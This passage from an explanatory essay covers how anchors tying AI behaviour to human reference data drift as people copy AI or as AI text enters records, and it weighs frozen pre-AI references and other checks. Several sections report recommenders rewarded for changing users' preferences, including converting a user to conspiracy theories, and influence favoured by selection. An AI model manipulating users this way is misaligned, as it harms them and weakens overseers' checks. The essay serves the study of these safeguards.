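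In the last case, refreshing the reference makes the anchor stricter, which a frozen reference could not do. But people can reject the action only if they notice it, and in the first round the AI takes it only once in about 70 opportunities.

### Predictions that change what they predict

Statisticians have studied a simpler version of this loop. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a prediction performative if it changes the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The usual response is to keep retraining the model on the new data.

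"Performative Prediction" distinguishes two possible end points for retraining. A model is performatively stable if it best predicts the data that appear once it is in use, so retraining would leave it unchanged. It is performatively optimal if it has the smallest possible error after counting its own effect on the data.

One of their examples, with numbers added, shows the difference. A program announces a probability *p* that a coin will land heads, and the announcement shifts the coin:

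actual probability of heads = 0.7 + 0.2 × (*p* − 0.5)

If the program starts by announcing 70%, retraining moves the announcement to 74%, then 74.8%, and eventually 75%, where it is accurate. But the program can get a lower average squared error by announcing 83%. The coin then lands heads only 77% of the time, so the announcement is wrong, but a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. A program that minimises its error while accounting for its own effect on the coin will therefore push the coin further than one that is only retrained.

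Retraining does not remove the influence either. The stable answer is 75%, compared with 70% at the start. The junction loop is also stable when everyone pushes in. Each new anchor then models people accurately, but that accuracy is not evidence that pushing in is safe.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the model only weakly influences the data and the measure of error meets certain conditions. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, extends this to cases where the influence is strong. Suppose that the time people spend watching a video depends 10% on its quality and 90% on how prominently the platform displays it, which depends on the platform's prediction. Hardt proves that repeated retraining still eventually ranks videos by quality, provided that the designers rescale the predictions each time. This happens because the effect of old predictions fades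 while quality contributes the same signal in every round.

This is reassuring about systems that only predict. It is less reassuring about an anchored AI, because that AI also pursues a reward that pushes it in the same direction every round. That reassurance also depends on some of the data staying independent of the model, whereas in the junction example the drivers themselves gradually change.

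### When training rewards influence over people

Training rewards an AI for influencing people if their later behaviour or opinions affect its score, and if the training process credits the actions that caused this effect. A KL penalty against a frozen imitator does not meet the first condition, because changing how real people drive does not change the imitator. If the imitator is rebuilt between separate training runs, the penalty does not meet the second condition, as long as each version of the AI learns only from its own score. In either case, the reward itself can still favour influence, for instance if it depends on users' approval.

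The incentive to change people's behaviour appears once training spans several refreshes. In the junction example, let the score be the reward minus the penalty, added up over rounds. An AI that maximises its score in each round separately earns 0.2 over two rounds and 1.6 over three. If it instead pushes in every time in the first round, it gets a reward of 5 and a penalty of 9.2, so it loses 4.2. But a tenth of drivers then copy it, which makes the next anchor far more lenient and brings its three-round total to 1.9. Pushing in every time in the first round therefore gives a higher total than maximising each round separately if training lasts three rounds, but a lower one if it lasts two.

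Carroll and colleagues find that the time horizon matters in a similar way when an AI learns from people's ratings. In their example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, but would want them if he became a conspiracy theorist. The AI loses 100 points when it first shows him one, and gains 100 points each time it does so after he has changed. An AI that maximises the total of the ratings Bob gives at each moment will convert him if it looks at least three steps ahead.

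A shorter horizon does not always help. Clickbait raises a user's interest now and damages their trust later, so a recommender that plans only one step ahead will choose it, while one that plans further ahead may not. Rating everything by Bob's original preferences doesn't solve the problem either. If he already believed in conspiracy theories when the AI learned his preferences, the AI would work to keep him believing them. Retraining on his current preferences might change nothing, because he would ask for more of the same.

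Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives for an AI whose user can change. Each objective either rewards some undesirable influence on the user or is so cautious that the AI may do nothing useful. The comparison uses small constructed examples, which show that these incentives are possible but not how strong they are in products. Carroll and colleagues also point out that influence is sometimes the purpose of a system, as with a tutor.

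Designers can unintentionally give a system an incentive to influence people. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) calls an incentive hidden if a behaviour would improve a system's performance but the system's learning method would not find that behaviour. The researchers tested this with a game in which a player who cooperates loses half a point now and gains a full point on the next move. They set up the learner to maximise only its score on the current move, so it should never cooperate.

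Ordinary learning algorithms almost always behaved as intended, which here meant not cooperating. The researchers then trained many learners in parallel and regularly replaced the worst with copies of the best. In large populations, learners often cooperated, because those that happened to do so got better results and survived. One standard algorithm, Q-learning, kept cooperating in three of five runs even without this selection. In a simulated news service, selection improved predictions of what users would click, and also made users' interests change faster and by more.

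The simulated users changed because the researchers programmed them to, so the experiment cannot show how easily a recommender would change real readers. But the selection effect could also occur outside the simulation. A company might train each version of a product against a fixed anchor and then keep the versions that score best on a refreshed human-likeness metric. Versions whose habits had spread among users would have an advantage, even though no training run had rewarded that spread.

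Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that each learner's changes benefited another learner. This largely worked in the simple game but not in the news simulation.

### The lock-in hypothesis

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that feedback between people and language models will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs that new evidence can hardly change. In their mathematical model, people try to estimate an unknown number. Each round, every person takes a noisy measurement and reports a belief to an AI, which combines the reports and sends the result back to everyone. People treat this result as independent evidence even though it contains their own earlier reports, so they count the same evidence repeatedly.

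The outcome depends on

number of people × AI's trust in each person × each person's trust in the AI

where a trust of 1 means taking the other's stated confidence at face value. If the product is below 1, everyone's estimate approaches the truth. If it is above 1, the group becomes ever more confident in a wrong answer. Each round of measurement adds a fixed amount of real evidence, while the double-counted confidence multiplies, so early errors overwhelm later measurements. With 100 people, trust above 0.1 in both directions is enough.

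That threshold looks easy to cross because the AI adds up people's confidence as if they were independent. If it instead gave each of the 100 people a weight of 1/100, the product would equal people's trust in the AI, and lock-in would occur only if they trusted its beliefs more than their own. Qiu and colleagues accept that trust tends to fall as groups grow, and that fact-checking and AI abilities learned independently of people work against lock-in.

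Keeping track of where each report came from may also remedy double counting. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) describes language models trained to discount reports that only relay earlier ones. In a simulated loop with simulated people, this training cut the drift and later errors from double counting by 65% to 91% on average. However, the method needs to know which reports are relayed, and nothing marks a driver's habit as copied from an AI.

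Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small language model playing people with opinions on topics from a Reddit debating forum. Another copy played an authority that summarised their views and sent the summary back. On all four topics, the group converged near one end of the range of opinion. But the researchers had told the simulated people to consult and trust the authority, and gave them no new evidence about the topics. Language models may also converge more readily than people. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI-only groups lost diversity as they revised stories, while groups that included people preserved it better.

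Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 conversations that real users had with ChatGPT through a website over about a year. They measured the diversity of the ideas about morality, politics and religion in users' messages. Over the year, diversity fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. The trend in diversity turned downward at each of the three switches between model versions that they could study. Among the most active 1% of users, all six ways of measuring the effect pointed to a loss, but only two were statistically significant, and the main one was not.

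This evidence only weakly supports lock-in. The researchers assume that other influences change smoothly, and so attribute a sudden turn to the new version. But a new version differs in many ways besides its training on more recent human data, and it may attract different uses. A person who asks about fewer moral topics has not necessarily changed any moral belief. Qiu and colleagues say they are not certain why the drops occur, and call for randomised experiments. A useful comparison would be an update that changed a model's abilities without adding new human data.

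### AI output in records of human behaviour

A refresh can go wrong even if people have not changed, because new "human" records may contain AI-written text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 24% of webpages open to automated collection contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025 and by 8.1 points a year after that. The estimate corrects for detectors' mistakes, partly by checking how often they flagged pages from before 2022, when humans wrote nearly all text.

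The share was 11.6% on the most widely linked sites, such as the Internet Archive, and 27.5% on the least linked, which include small businesses and personal pages. A designer could reduce the AI content by collecting text only from prominent sites, but would then model institutions more than ordinary people.

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports a lower figure, finding significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language pages in July 2026. It counted only pages that a detector flagged, without Visokay and colleagues' statistical correction, which may explain part of the difference. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release, the share was over a third, and this figure matters more for a refresh because a refresh depends on new text. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports an analysis by the firm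 Graphite, which found that about half of new English-language articles were mainly AI-generated, a share that had barely changed since early 2025.

Designers could instead pay people for new data, but some of those people use chatbots too. Stanford University's business school reports that in a survey of about 800 people who take part in studies through the platform Prolific, nearly a third said they had used language models for some of their survey work. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed researchers. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from online workers, 44 had seen answers produced by language models. About 57% of those 44 said they had excluded such answers, and 14% said they had kept them without special treatment.

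Direct measurements vary a great deal:

- *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* compared keystrokes with final answers for 928 Prolific participants in mid-2025. Despite measures to deter cheating, about 9% submitted answers that they had apparently not composed themselves.
- *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports evident signs of language models in up to 45% of submissions to one laboratory's studies.
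- Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies as probably not written by a person, but 16% of 400 responses from Amazon Mechanical Turk.

The low figure comes from a study that Prolific funded and that used Prolific's own detector. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had shown that chatbots could complete surveys undetected, objected that outsiders cannot check the tool. The study also recruited participants with good records, and it was mainly designed to detect programs that complete whole surveys, rather than people who ask a chatbot to draft one answer, which is probably a more common problem.

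Even a modest share of mislabelled records can weaken an anchor. Suppose drivers at the junction never change their behaviour, but in every refresh 10% of the supposedly human records come from the current AI. The AI then pushes in 1.5%, 19%, 74% and 92% of the time in the first four rounds and settles at 94%, almost as if people had been copying it, although real drivers still push in only once in 10,000 times.

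A model that only imitated those records would not have this problem. Hardt proves that when each new training set mixes real text with the previous model's output, the model approaches the real distribution as long as the supply of real text does not shrink too quickly. If 10% of each training set is AI output, each round removes 90% of the remaining error. At the junction, the AI's reward multiplies the odds of pushing in again before its output enters the next set of records, so even 90% real data cannot bring the AI back to the real distribution.

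Engineers can correct mislabelling by removing the AI's output or by watching people produce the data, but neither helps if people have really changed. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) argues that filtering out AI text and commissioning new human text can keep AI output out of a dataset but cannot make the people who write the text independent of AI again.

Bestvater and colleagues found that em dashes had become roughly twice as common on webpages since 2023, and that words such as "delve" and "testament" had become more than twice as common. Some writers may have picked up these habits, but others are publishing a chatbot's text, and text from the web often cannot show which has happened. The unscripted podcasts that Yakura and colleagues studied are better evidence of change in people.

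Some records fall between the two. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), people labelled texts on subjective questions while seeing a language model's suggestions. They often accepted the suggestions, which substantially changed the mix of labels. Language models scored higher when the researchers graded them against these labels. Removing AI-written text would not have caught the problem, because a person had approved each label. To find out whether the participants' own judgement had changed, the researchers would have had to ask them to label new texts without suggestions.

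## Would a record of behaviour from before AI solve the problem?

A frozen reference is a human reference distribution that engineers build from records up to a fixed date and never update. If that date is before people began learning from AI, nothing they later copy from AI can change the reference. At the junction, the AI would still push in 1.5% of the time, however many drivers took up the habit. But the reference would also exclude everything else that people learn or reconsider after that date.

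### References that already exist

Go players can already download something close to a fixed record of how people played before AI. In July 2024 KataGo's developers released a network that imitates human players instead of playing to win. According to KataGo's *New Human-like Play and Analysis*, they trained it on a large number of human games to predict how players of different ranks and periods would move. KataGo's documentation lists profiles for ranks from 20 kyu, a beginner's rank, to 9 dan, each available in the opening style of 2016, before AlphaZero, and in the modern style. Other profiles imitate professionals and strong trainees in any year from 1800 to 2023.

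The documentation also has a recipe for play that is human in style but stronger. The program picks each move with a probability given by

AI(*a*) ∝ human(*a*) × exp( utility(*a*) / 0.5 )

where utility rises by 1 for every 50 percentage points of win rate, with an adjustment for the score. This is the best policy under a KL(AI from human) penalty with β at 0.5, and the name of the relevant setting refers to piKL. Anyone who combines the recipe with a pre-AlphaZero profile has a Go engine with a frozen anchor.

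The separation between periods may not be perfect. A single network learned from games of every period, with the period as one of its inputs, so modern habits could influence its predictions for 1990. Each year's profile also uses games from the surrounding years, so the one for 2016 probably includes games played after AlphaGo's victory. A separate network trained only on games up to the chosen date would be a stricter reference.

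For text, the simplest frozen reference is an old language model. GPT-2 XL, a baseline in *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026), was trained on text from no later than 2019, well before ChatGPT. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes two families of models with annual cutoffs. ChronoGPT has a version for each year from 1999 to 2024, and TiMaGPT has one for each year from 2011 to 2022. Their developers wanted to test forecasts using models whose training text didn't include the outcome. These models are small by current standards. Luo and colleagues put the largest of the models with annual cutoffs at 4 billion parameters.

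The larger date-limited models stop much earlier, partly for legal reasons. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text published before 1931. They chose that cutoff because works published before then are in the public domain in the United States. Luo and colleagues' own model, TypewriterLM, stops at 1913.

Asking a current model to write as if it were 1884 is easier than training a model with that limit built in, but it does not produce the same result. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) draws this distinction. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested both approaches with 866 questions based on texts from 1831 to 1930. When told to write in the style of a given year, GPT-6 Astra produced prose that a trained classifier dated to within about four years. But it exaggerated the period style,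 for example by adding "thees" and "thous" where they did not belong.

For an anchor, accurate probabilities matter more than convincing prose, and training on older text improved accuracy. Underwood and colleagues gave models a choice between authentic passages and false ones, and counted how often the models gave the authentic passage the highest probability. On fill-in-the-gap questions, talkie, which was trained on older text, was right 39.5% of the time, compared with 18.2% for a model of the same design trained on the modern web. Underwood and colleagues still conclude that no model they tested is reliable enough for research on how probable a statement was in its time.

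Simpler records have also stopped at a fixed date. The wordfreq project estimated how often people use each word in more than 40 languages, from sources such as Wikipedia, books, news and social media, but its data stop at 2021. Its creator, Robyn Speer, wrote that generative AI had "polluted the data", as Research Live's *Language research project ceases as generative AI has ‘polluted the data’* reports. Another reason Speer gives, in *Why wordfreq will not be updated*, is that people now distrust anyone who collects large amounts of text, since most such collecting serves to train AI. A list of word frequencies cannot act as an anchor because it ignores context, but it can show whether an AI's vocabulary would have been ordinary in 2021.

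### Choosing the date

Behaviour seldom divides cleanly into before and after AI. Cerioli and colleagues found that professional Go was already changing from about 2008, and young chess players' accuracy jumped in about 1999, when strong engines ran on home computers. An earlier cutoff also leaves less data. More than half of the Go games in Beheim's archive date from after 2007, and nearly all those from before 1945 are Japanese.

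The cutoff date only has to come before the system being checked, or others likely to share its errors, began to influence people. A chess reference from 2010 contains many moves learned from conventional engines but none learned from AlphaZero, which did not yet exist. The designer can also try several dates. The leading new corner pattern in Go was almost absent until 2017, so its surprise is high whether the reference stops in 2000 or in 2015. If the result changes with the date, as it might for a player's readiness to leave several fights unsettled, the designer should report the whole range.

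Wrong dates in the records are harder to deal with. TypewriterLM had information about the 1964 Civil Rights Act, which Luo and colleagues traced to periodicals that the library catalogue had dated by the year they began, so later volumes passed the filter. Levine and colleagues found that talkie had information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. They name modern introductions and footnotes in old books as one source of such facts.

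Luo and colleagues tested whether later text had leaked into the models' training data by asking the models about events after their cutoffs. No model showed knowledge of more than 0.9% of these events. But the better of the two conversational versions of TypewriterLM showed knowledge of only about a fifth of the events from before 1913, so the test would miss a good deal of leaked text that was in the training data but that the model could not recall.

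AI can also influence a model trained on old text after its main training. To make talkie answer questions, Levine and colleagues trained it on replies that Anthropic's model Claude had scored, and an earlier, smaller version wrote in listicles after this training. An engineer who wants an anchor can avoid the problem by using the model from before that stage.

### Situations the old records lack

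Nobody programmed digital computers in 1930, so a model trained on text from before 1931 could not tell sensible programming from reckless programming. When Levine and colleagues showed such models some examples of Python code and asked for more, the only correct programs were one line long or small changes to the examples. A reference from 2021 has the same gap for newer kinds of work, such as supervising a team of AI agents.

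The gap between an old record and the present widens every year, and a surprise score does not distinguish unfamiliarity caused by that gap from bad behaviour. Levine and colleagues measured how surprising nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events were to talkie. Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s. An ordinary action in an unfamiliar setting can score as high as a terrible one when the reference is old. Cohen and colleagues' argument about unprecedented events also applies more strongly to a frozen reference, which encounters more such events as time passes.

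Some of the unfamiliarity comes only from wording, which designers can correct. Luo and colleagues took a test of everyday common sense, kept the questions that did not depend on modern life, and had Claude rewrite them in the prose of about 1800. For example, "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth".

| Model | Training text ends | Correct, modern wording | Correct, old wording |
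|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 32.3% | 36.0% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 36.2% | 40.0% |
| talkie | 1930 | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 48.2% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 66.2% | 54.0% |

All the changes except talkie's are statistically significant. Restating a new situation in older terms before scoring it should therefore remove some false alarms.

When the situation itself is new, it is best not to use the frozen reference to make the decision. The designer can measure how improbable the situation is under the reference before considering any action. If it is far less probable than usual, the AI should ask a person for help, as Cohen and colleagues' pessimistic imitator does when its hypotheses disagree. The AI would ask for help more often as the reference aged.

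### Improvements that the anchor penalises

A record of behaviour from before AI can miss improvements in human understanding that AI made possible. One example is a Go problem from the 1700s, Problem 120 in a classic Japanese collection, which is reputed to be the hardest ever composed. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks*, a specially trained network found several key moves in 2019 that people had missed. Researchers then spent years working through the consequences and came to understand the problem much better.

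Suppose a pre-2019 reference gives such a move a probability of 1 in 10,000, and that the move wins for certain while every other move loses. Ignoring the score, its utility is 2 units higher than theirs. Under KataGo's recipe, its odds rise by a factor of exp(2/0.5), or about 55, so the anchored engine plays the only winning move about 0.5% of the time. Reducing the divisor from 0.5 to 0.1 would make the engine play it almost always, but would weaken the anchor just as much against every other unusual move.

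A frozen anchor based on the imitator network will also penalise some good moves that professionals in 2015 would have found by reading ahead. KataGo's developers compare the network's raw prediction to a top player's first instinct, before any reading ahead. Without that reading, the network is less accurate at high ranks.

A safety anchor can tolerate some of this, since it has to keep the AI away from disasters and does not have to play well. For improvements that matter, designers can mix approved actions into the old reference one at a time. The formula is the same as for drift, but the designers choose the weight, and a new action enters because somebody has checked it rather than because it has spread. They have to choose the weight carefully, since at the junction even 1% would let the AI push in 60% of the time. Reviewers also have to judge each action without relying on its popularity,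 which is feasible for a Go problem but much harder for a new way of comforting a patient.

### Norms that have changed since

TypewriterLM learned from books written when most British and American women could not vote in national elections. An anchor built on it would encode that exclusion as normal. Luo et al. and Levine et al. both warn that their models can produce offensive text. Published writing also over-represents the elite, as Underwood et al. point out, so an anchor built on old texts preserves the norms of the people who got into print rather than those of the whole population.

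A reference meant to exclude AI's influence on language can stop in 2021 instead of 1913, which makes this problem much smaller for now. When a norm has changed through an open process, such as a new law, designers can add the new rule and let it override the reference, without waiting for records of people obeying it. Informal changes are harder to handle. If people come to see some joke as cruel, no vote or statute marks the change, and some of them may have come to that view while talking to a chatbot. By 2041, a reference from 2021 will be 20 years out of date on informal norms like this. Updating it would bring back the feedback between the AI and the people it learns from.

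### Scoring one action against two references

Designers do not have to choose between an old reference and a new one, because they can score the same action against both. At the junction, pushing in has a surprise of 9.2 nats under the original reference and 3.0 nats once 5% of drivers have taken it up. The difference,

surprise under old − surprise under new = ln[ new(*a*) / old(*a*) ]

is 6.2 nats. That much of the action's apparent human-likeness comes from drift.

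Averaging this difference over everything the AI does gives KL(AI from old) − KL(AI from new). With an anchor fitted to the newer drivers, the AI pushes in 89% of the time, which puts it 7.8 nats from the old drivers but only 2.3 nats from the new ones. A human-likeness metric based on the newer drivers would therefore understate the AI's departure from the original behaviour by 5.5 nats. The average can miss rare actions. If the AI pushed in only once in 1,000 times, the same 6.2-nat difference would add less than 0.01 nats to the average, so designers should also look at the largest differences for single actions.

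The two scores can combine in four ways:

| Old surprise | New surprise | What has happened | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | People did this before and still do | Starting near a corner in Go |
| High | Low | People have taken it up since | The leading new corner pattern |
| Low | High | People have given it up | Corner patterns that professionals dropped after 2017 |
| High | High | People have never done it | A teacher who answers every remark with silence |

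An ordinary anchor already penalises actions in the last row. The comparison is most useful for actions in the second row, which a refreshed reference would not flag.

In Go, this comparison takes two queries to KataGo's human network, one with the 9-dan profile from before AlphaZero and one with the modern 9-dan profile. The documentation suggests a similar comparison between ranks, to find mistakes that a slightly stronger player would avoid. Both answers come from the same network, so some of its errors should cancel. For text, the 2021 and 2024 versions of ChronoGPT would make a better pair than talkie and its modern twin, whose training texts differ in nearly every way. Underwood and colleagues found that style can affect the probability a model assigns to a long answer more than content does, so a comparison across a century would mostly flag modern phrasing.

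Measuring drift in rare actions also requires many old records. If nobody took an action in 30,000 recorded opportunities, its true rate was probably below 1 in 10,000, which puts its old surprise at 9.2 nats or more. With only 3,000 records, that lower bound falls to 6.9 nats, and the provable drift shrinks from 6.2 nats to 3.9. The half-hour of driving that was enough for Cornelisse and colleagues' simulated drivers would provide almost no evidence about a manoeuvre this rare.

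A large difference is a reason to review an action, but it does not show that the action is bad. In Brinkmann and colleagues' puzzle, stating the winning strategy was about 3 nats less surprising in the populations that had learned from machines, and that strategy was the best one available. A difference also does not show that AI caused the change, since drivers might push in more often because a road has new markings. A small difference does not show that an action is good, because people may already have had the bad habit before AI.

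Designers can also use both references to decide when the AI should ask for help. With the two references as its hypotheses, a pessimistic imitator at the junction would ask a person 5% of the time, the share of behaviour on which the references differ. It would ask more often if people had changed more.

### Keeping some people or answers free of AI

A group of people who never use the AI could provide a reference that is both current and unexposed. Brinkmann and colleagues created such groups for their puzzle, and South Korea's military service created one by accident among Go players, but these groups were temporary. Keeping a group unexposed for years would mean asking its members to do without a useful tool, and a professional Go player who agreed would probably lose more games. The volunteers would be unusual people, and they could still pick up the AI's habits from others, since a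 Go player who never opens KataGo will soon face opponents who use its corner patterns.

Delaying access to AI would be a smaller sacrifice than denying it. If a health service introduced an AI system in a randomly chosen half of its hospitals a year before the rest, researchers could use the later hospitals to see how doctors were changing without it. The Polish colonoscopy study lacked such a comparison. The later hospitals would provide an unexposed reference for only a year, but it would help researchers work out when and why a new reference came to differ from an old one.

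Engineers can split the reference by exposure to AI without asking anyone to stop using it. They fit one model to people who use the AI and another to people who don't, then compare the two. The Go researchers could only approximate this, using age and nationality in place of records of who studied with an engine. Collecting such records is the main difficulty, and it intrudes on people's privacy. People also choose whether to use AI, so the two groups may have differed before any of them used it.

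Another method is to have people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Participants in Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces did this on every trial, yet their first answers still moved most of the way towards the biased network's. This method stops people from copying the AI's current answer, but they can still apply what they learned from its earlier answers.

Frequently replacing the judges would help, as long as the new ones had not used a similar system elsewhere. But each case they judge takes human work that the AI was supposed to save. Organisations could reduce this work by having people judge only a random sample of cases, though a sample will contain few of the rare actions that matter most for safety.

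### Checks that do not ask how human an action is

Drift in human behaviour cannot weaken a check that doesn't refer to it. A formal proof is the clearest example. A proof-checking program accepts an argument only if each step follows from stated rules, whether or not a person would have thought of it. Mathematicians and some software engineers already work this way. The difficulty is stating precisely what to prove. An engineer can define a collision and perhaps prove that a simple controller avoids one under stated assumptions, but nobody has a formal definition of considerate driving.

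Consistency tests need less precision. Rotating or reflecting a Go board gives eight versions of the same position, which a perfect evaluator would rate equally. KataGo's network does not quite do this, and its documentation describes an option to average over all eight to reduce noise. The eight results could also serve as a test, because if they differ widely, the network is probably misjudging the position. This test takes eight evaluations instead of one and would catch only errors that depend on orientation. If a network overrates a ring of stones, it will probably do so in every orientation, and the test would miss the error.

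An AI can also check its own work. Underwood and colleagues took models' low-scoring answers and asked each model to choose between its own answer and the authentic one. All the reasoning models did better than chance, choosing the authentic answer 71% to 84% of the time, so they could often recognise faults in what they had written. But the test supplied a correct answer for comparison, which people usually lack when they need the check, and each reasoning model still chose its own answer at least 16% of the time.
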